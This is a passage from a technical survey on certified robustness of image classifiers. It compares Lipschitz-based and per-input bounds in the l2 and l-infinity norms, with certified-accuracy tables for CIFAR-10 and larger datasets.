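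A suitable residual layer can also solve the problem with ReLUs. The convex potential layer subtracts a ReLU term from its input, and in one dimension it can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The slope of the subtracted term always lies between 0 and 2, so the slope of the difference lies between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two parts would give a looser bound of 1 + 2 = 3.

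*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies these designs beyond simple image classifiers, to DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. It describes the product of the layer constants as a meaningful certificate for such networks.

### Bringing the input back in

Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of bound. For each image, they use interval bounds to find the neurons that are always off within the ball. They delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices and multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns cannot increase a spectral norm, so the result is at least as tight as the global product bound.

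To allow more deletions, they cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that a neuron whose input stays above the cap also has a constant output. An extra term in the loss rewards constant neurons. In some layers, this lets them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

The gain depends mostly on using the local bound during training. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained for a global bound, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound raised it to 54.3%. The global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% were either misclassified or successfully attacked. Only the remaining 13.8% required a separate calculation for each image.

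### Certified accuracy in ℓ2

The table shows how training has changed the comparison on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). All rows but the last come from Huang and colleagues, who used the same arrangement of six convolutional and two fully connected layers throughout. The last row is from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

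| Training | Bound used for the certificate | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Wong and Kolter | per-input | 60.1% | 50.9% |
| GloRo with ReLU | weight-only | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| GloRo with MaxMin | weight-only | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Orthogonal layers with MaxMin | weight-only | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Local bound with MaxMin | both | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| BRONet-L, 2025 | weight-only | 81.6% | 70.6% |

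With ReLUs, the per-input method certified slightly more images than GloRo, but its clean accuracy was over 10 points lower. With MaxMin activations, the weight-only bound did clearly better. BRONet-L, a larger network built from block reflectors, certifies 57.2% of images at a radius of 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) claim even better clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with a 1-Lipschitz network that uses no convolutions. The network moves information between pixels by shifting parts of the image, which cannot enlarge a perturbation. On ImageNet, they trained versions with one to two billion parameters and report gains in certified accuracy of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. For comparison, *LipShiFT* (2025) reports 48.4% clean and 37.0% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255 for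 a 1-Lipschitz residual network trained with extra computer-generated images.

Even on these networks, the certified radius may be much smaller than the true radius. GloRo with MaxMin classified 69.2% of images correctly under attack but certified only 58.4%. Part of this gap may come from using one global constant for every image.

The main competitor in ℓ2 is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists it with Lipschitz networks as the current state of the art. The guarantee from smoothing holds only with high probability, applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the network, and can require 100,000 noisy copies per image.

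### Why standard Lipschitz networks fail in ℓ∞

The success of 1-Lipschitz networks in ℓ2 does not carry over easily to ℓ∞, as Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) also observe in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. A layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ only if the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that networks made of such layers and ordinary activations cannot robustly compute even a logical OR.

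Suppose a dataset has d + 1 points in d dimensions. The all-zero point belongs to class 0, and the d points with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere belong to class 1. Any two of these points are at ℓ∞ distance 1. The function max(x1, …, xd) − ½ separates the classes and is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ distance, which certifies a radius of ½ at each point.

Each input coordinate changes in only one of the d moves from the all-zero input to the other points, so its changes add up to 1. A first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the coordinates, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, so its changes also add up to at most 1. A 1-Lipschitz activation can't increase them, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Each of the two class scores therefore changes by at most 1/d per move on average.

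For at least one of the moves, the difference between the scores changes by at most 2/d. That move must change the predicted class, so the margin at one of its ends is at most 1/d. Since each score can change by ε, the certified radius at that end is at most 1/(2d). For 784 inputs, that is 0.0006 instead of 0.5. This limit holds for any width, any depth and any activation that acts on one neuron at a time.

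MaxMin avoids the theorem because it compares two neurons, but it needs many layers to find the maximum of a long list. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that ten layers are not enough for 784 inputs. This agrees with an earlier result on MNIST, where a shallow MaxMin network had 97.0% clean accuracy but 2.0% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

The ℓ∞-distance network solves the problem by changing the neuron. Each neuron computes the largest absolute difference between its inputs and a stored vector, then adds a bias. This operation is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and can represent a maximum directly. SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced, generalises it by sorting the absolute values and taking a weighted sum of the sorted list. If the weights fall by a constant factor from one place to the next, the sum equals the average maximum after randomly dropping some of the values, so training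 can use a maximum instead of sorting. Both are weight-only methods, but their networks do not consist of ordinary ReLU layers.

### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞

The SABR and STAPS figures below come from the 2025 paper on block reflectors, and the others come from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022). SortNet+MLP adds a small ordinary network on top of SortNet and certifies that part with interval bounds.

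| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Bound | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | STAPS | per-input | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| | SABR | per-input | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| | SortNet+MLP | both | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | weight-only | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| | SABR | per-input | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet+MLP | both | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| | IBP, 2021 | per-input | 25.7% | 17.6% |
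| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | SortNet+MLP | both | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| | CROWN-IBP | per-input | 16.2% | 8.7% |

At radius 2/255, per-input certifiers lead by almost 6 points and also have much better clean accuracy. At 8/255, SortNet leads by 5 points, possibly because per-input relaxations loosen as the ball grows, while SortNet's Lipschitz constant is the same at every radius. The comparisons on the two larger datasets do not include SABR or MTL-IBP, so they don't show which kind of bound is currently better there.

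BRONet-L shows how much the choice of norm matters. Dividing its ℓ2 radius of 108/255 by √3072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, at which BRONet-L certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images, 20 points below SABR at nearly the same radius. Yet under an ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255, BRONet-L classified 68.8% of images correctly and SABR's network 65.8%. BRONet-L may be just as robust at this radius, but its ℓ2 bound cannot prove it. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack was only 21.0%.

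### The cost in accuracy, and ordinary networks

Certified training still reduces clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 87.5%, higher than any certified network in the tables above, including the much larger BRONet-L. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the best certified networks misclassify a fifth of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255 and almost half at 8/255.

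Some of this loss comes from the bound. If a network's estimated Lipschitz constant is too high, training has to make the network smoother than robustness requires. Limited capacity also contributes. Wang, Prakriya and Jha cite evidence that a network needs many more parameters to be both accurate and smooth, and the gains from the billion-parameter versions of LipNeXt are consistent with this.

None of these certified accuracies apply to networks trained in the ordinary way. On Huang and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, 32.5% of the images withstood the attack, but the certified accuracy was 0.0%. Jovanović and colleagues found that certified robustness usually stays low for every relaxation they tested, even after training on adversarial examples. They note that a network is usually easiest to certify with the relaxation used to train it. The figures above therefore compare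 combinations of training method, architecture and bound. A bound that does well in them may be useless on a network that someone else has trained.
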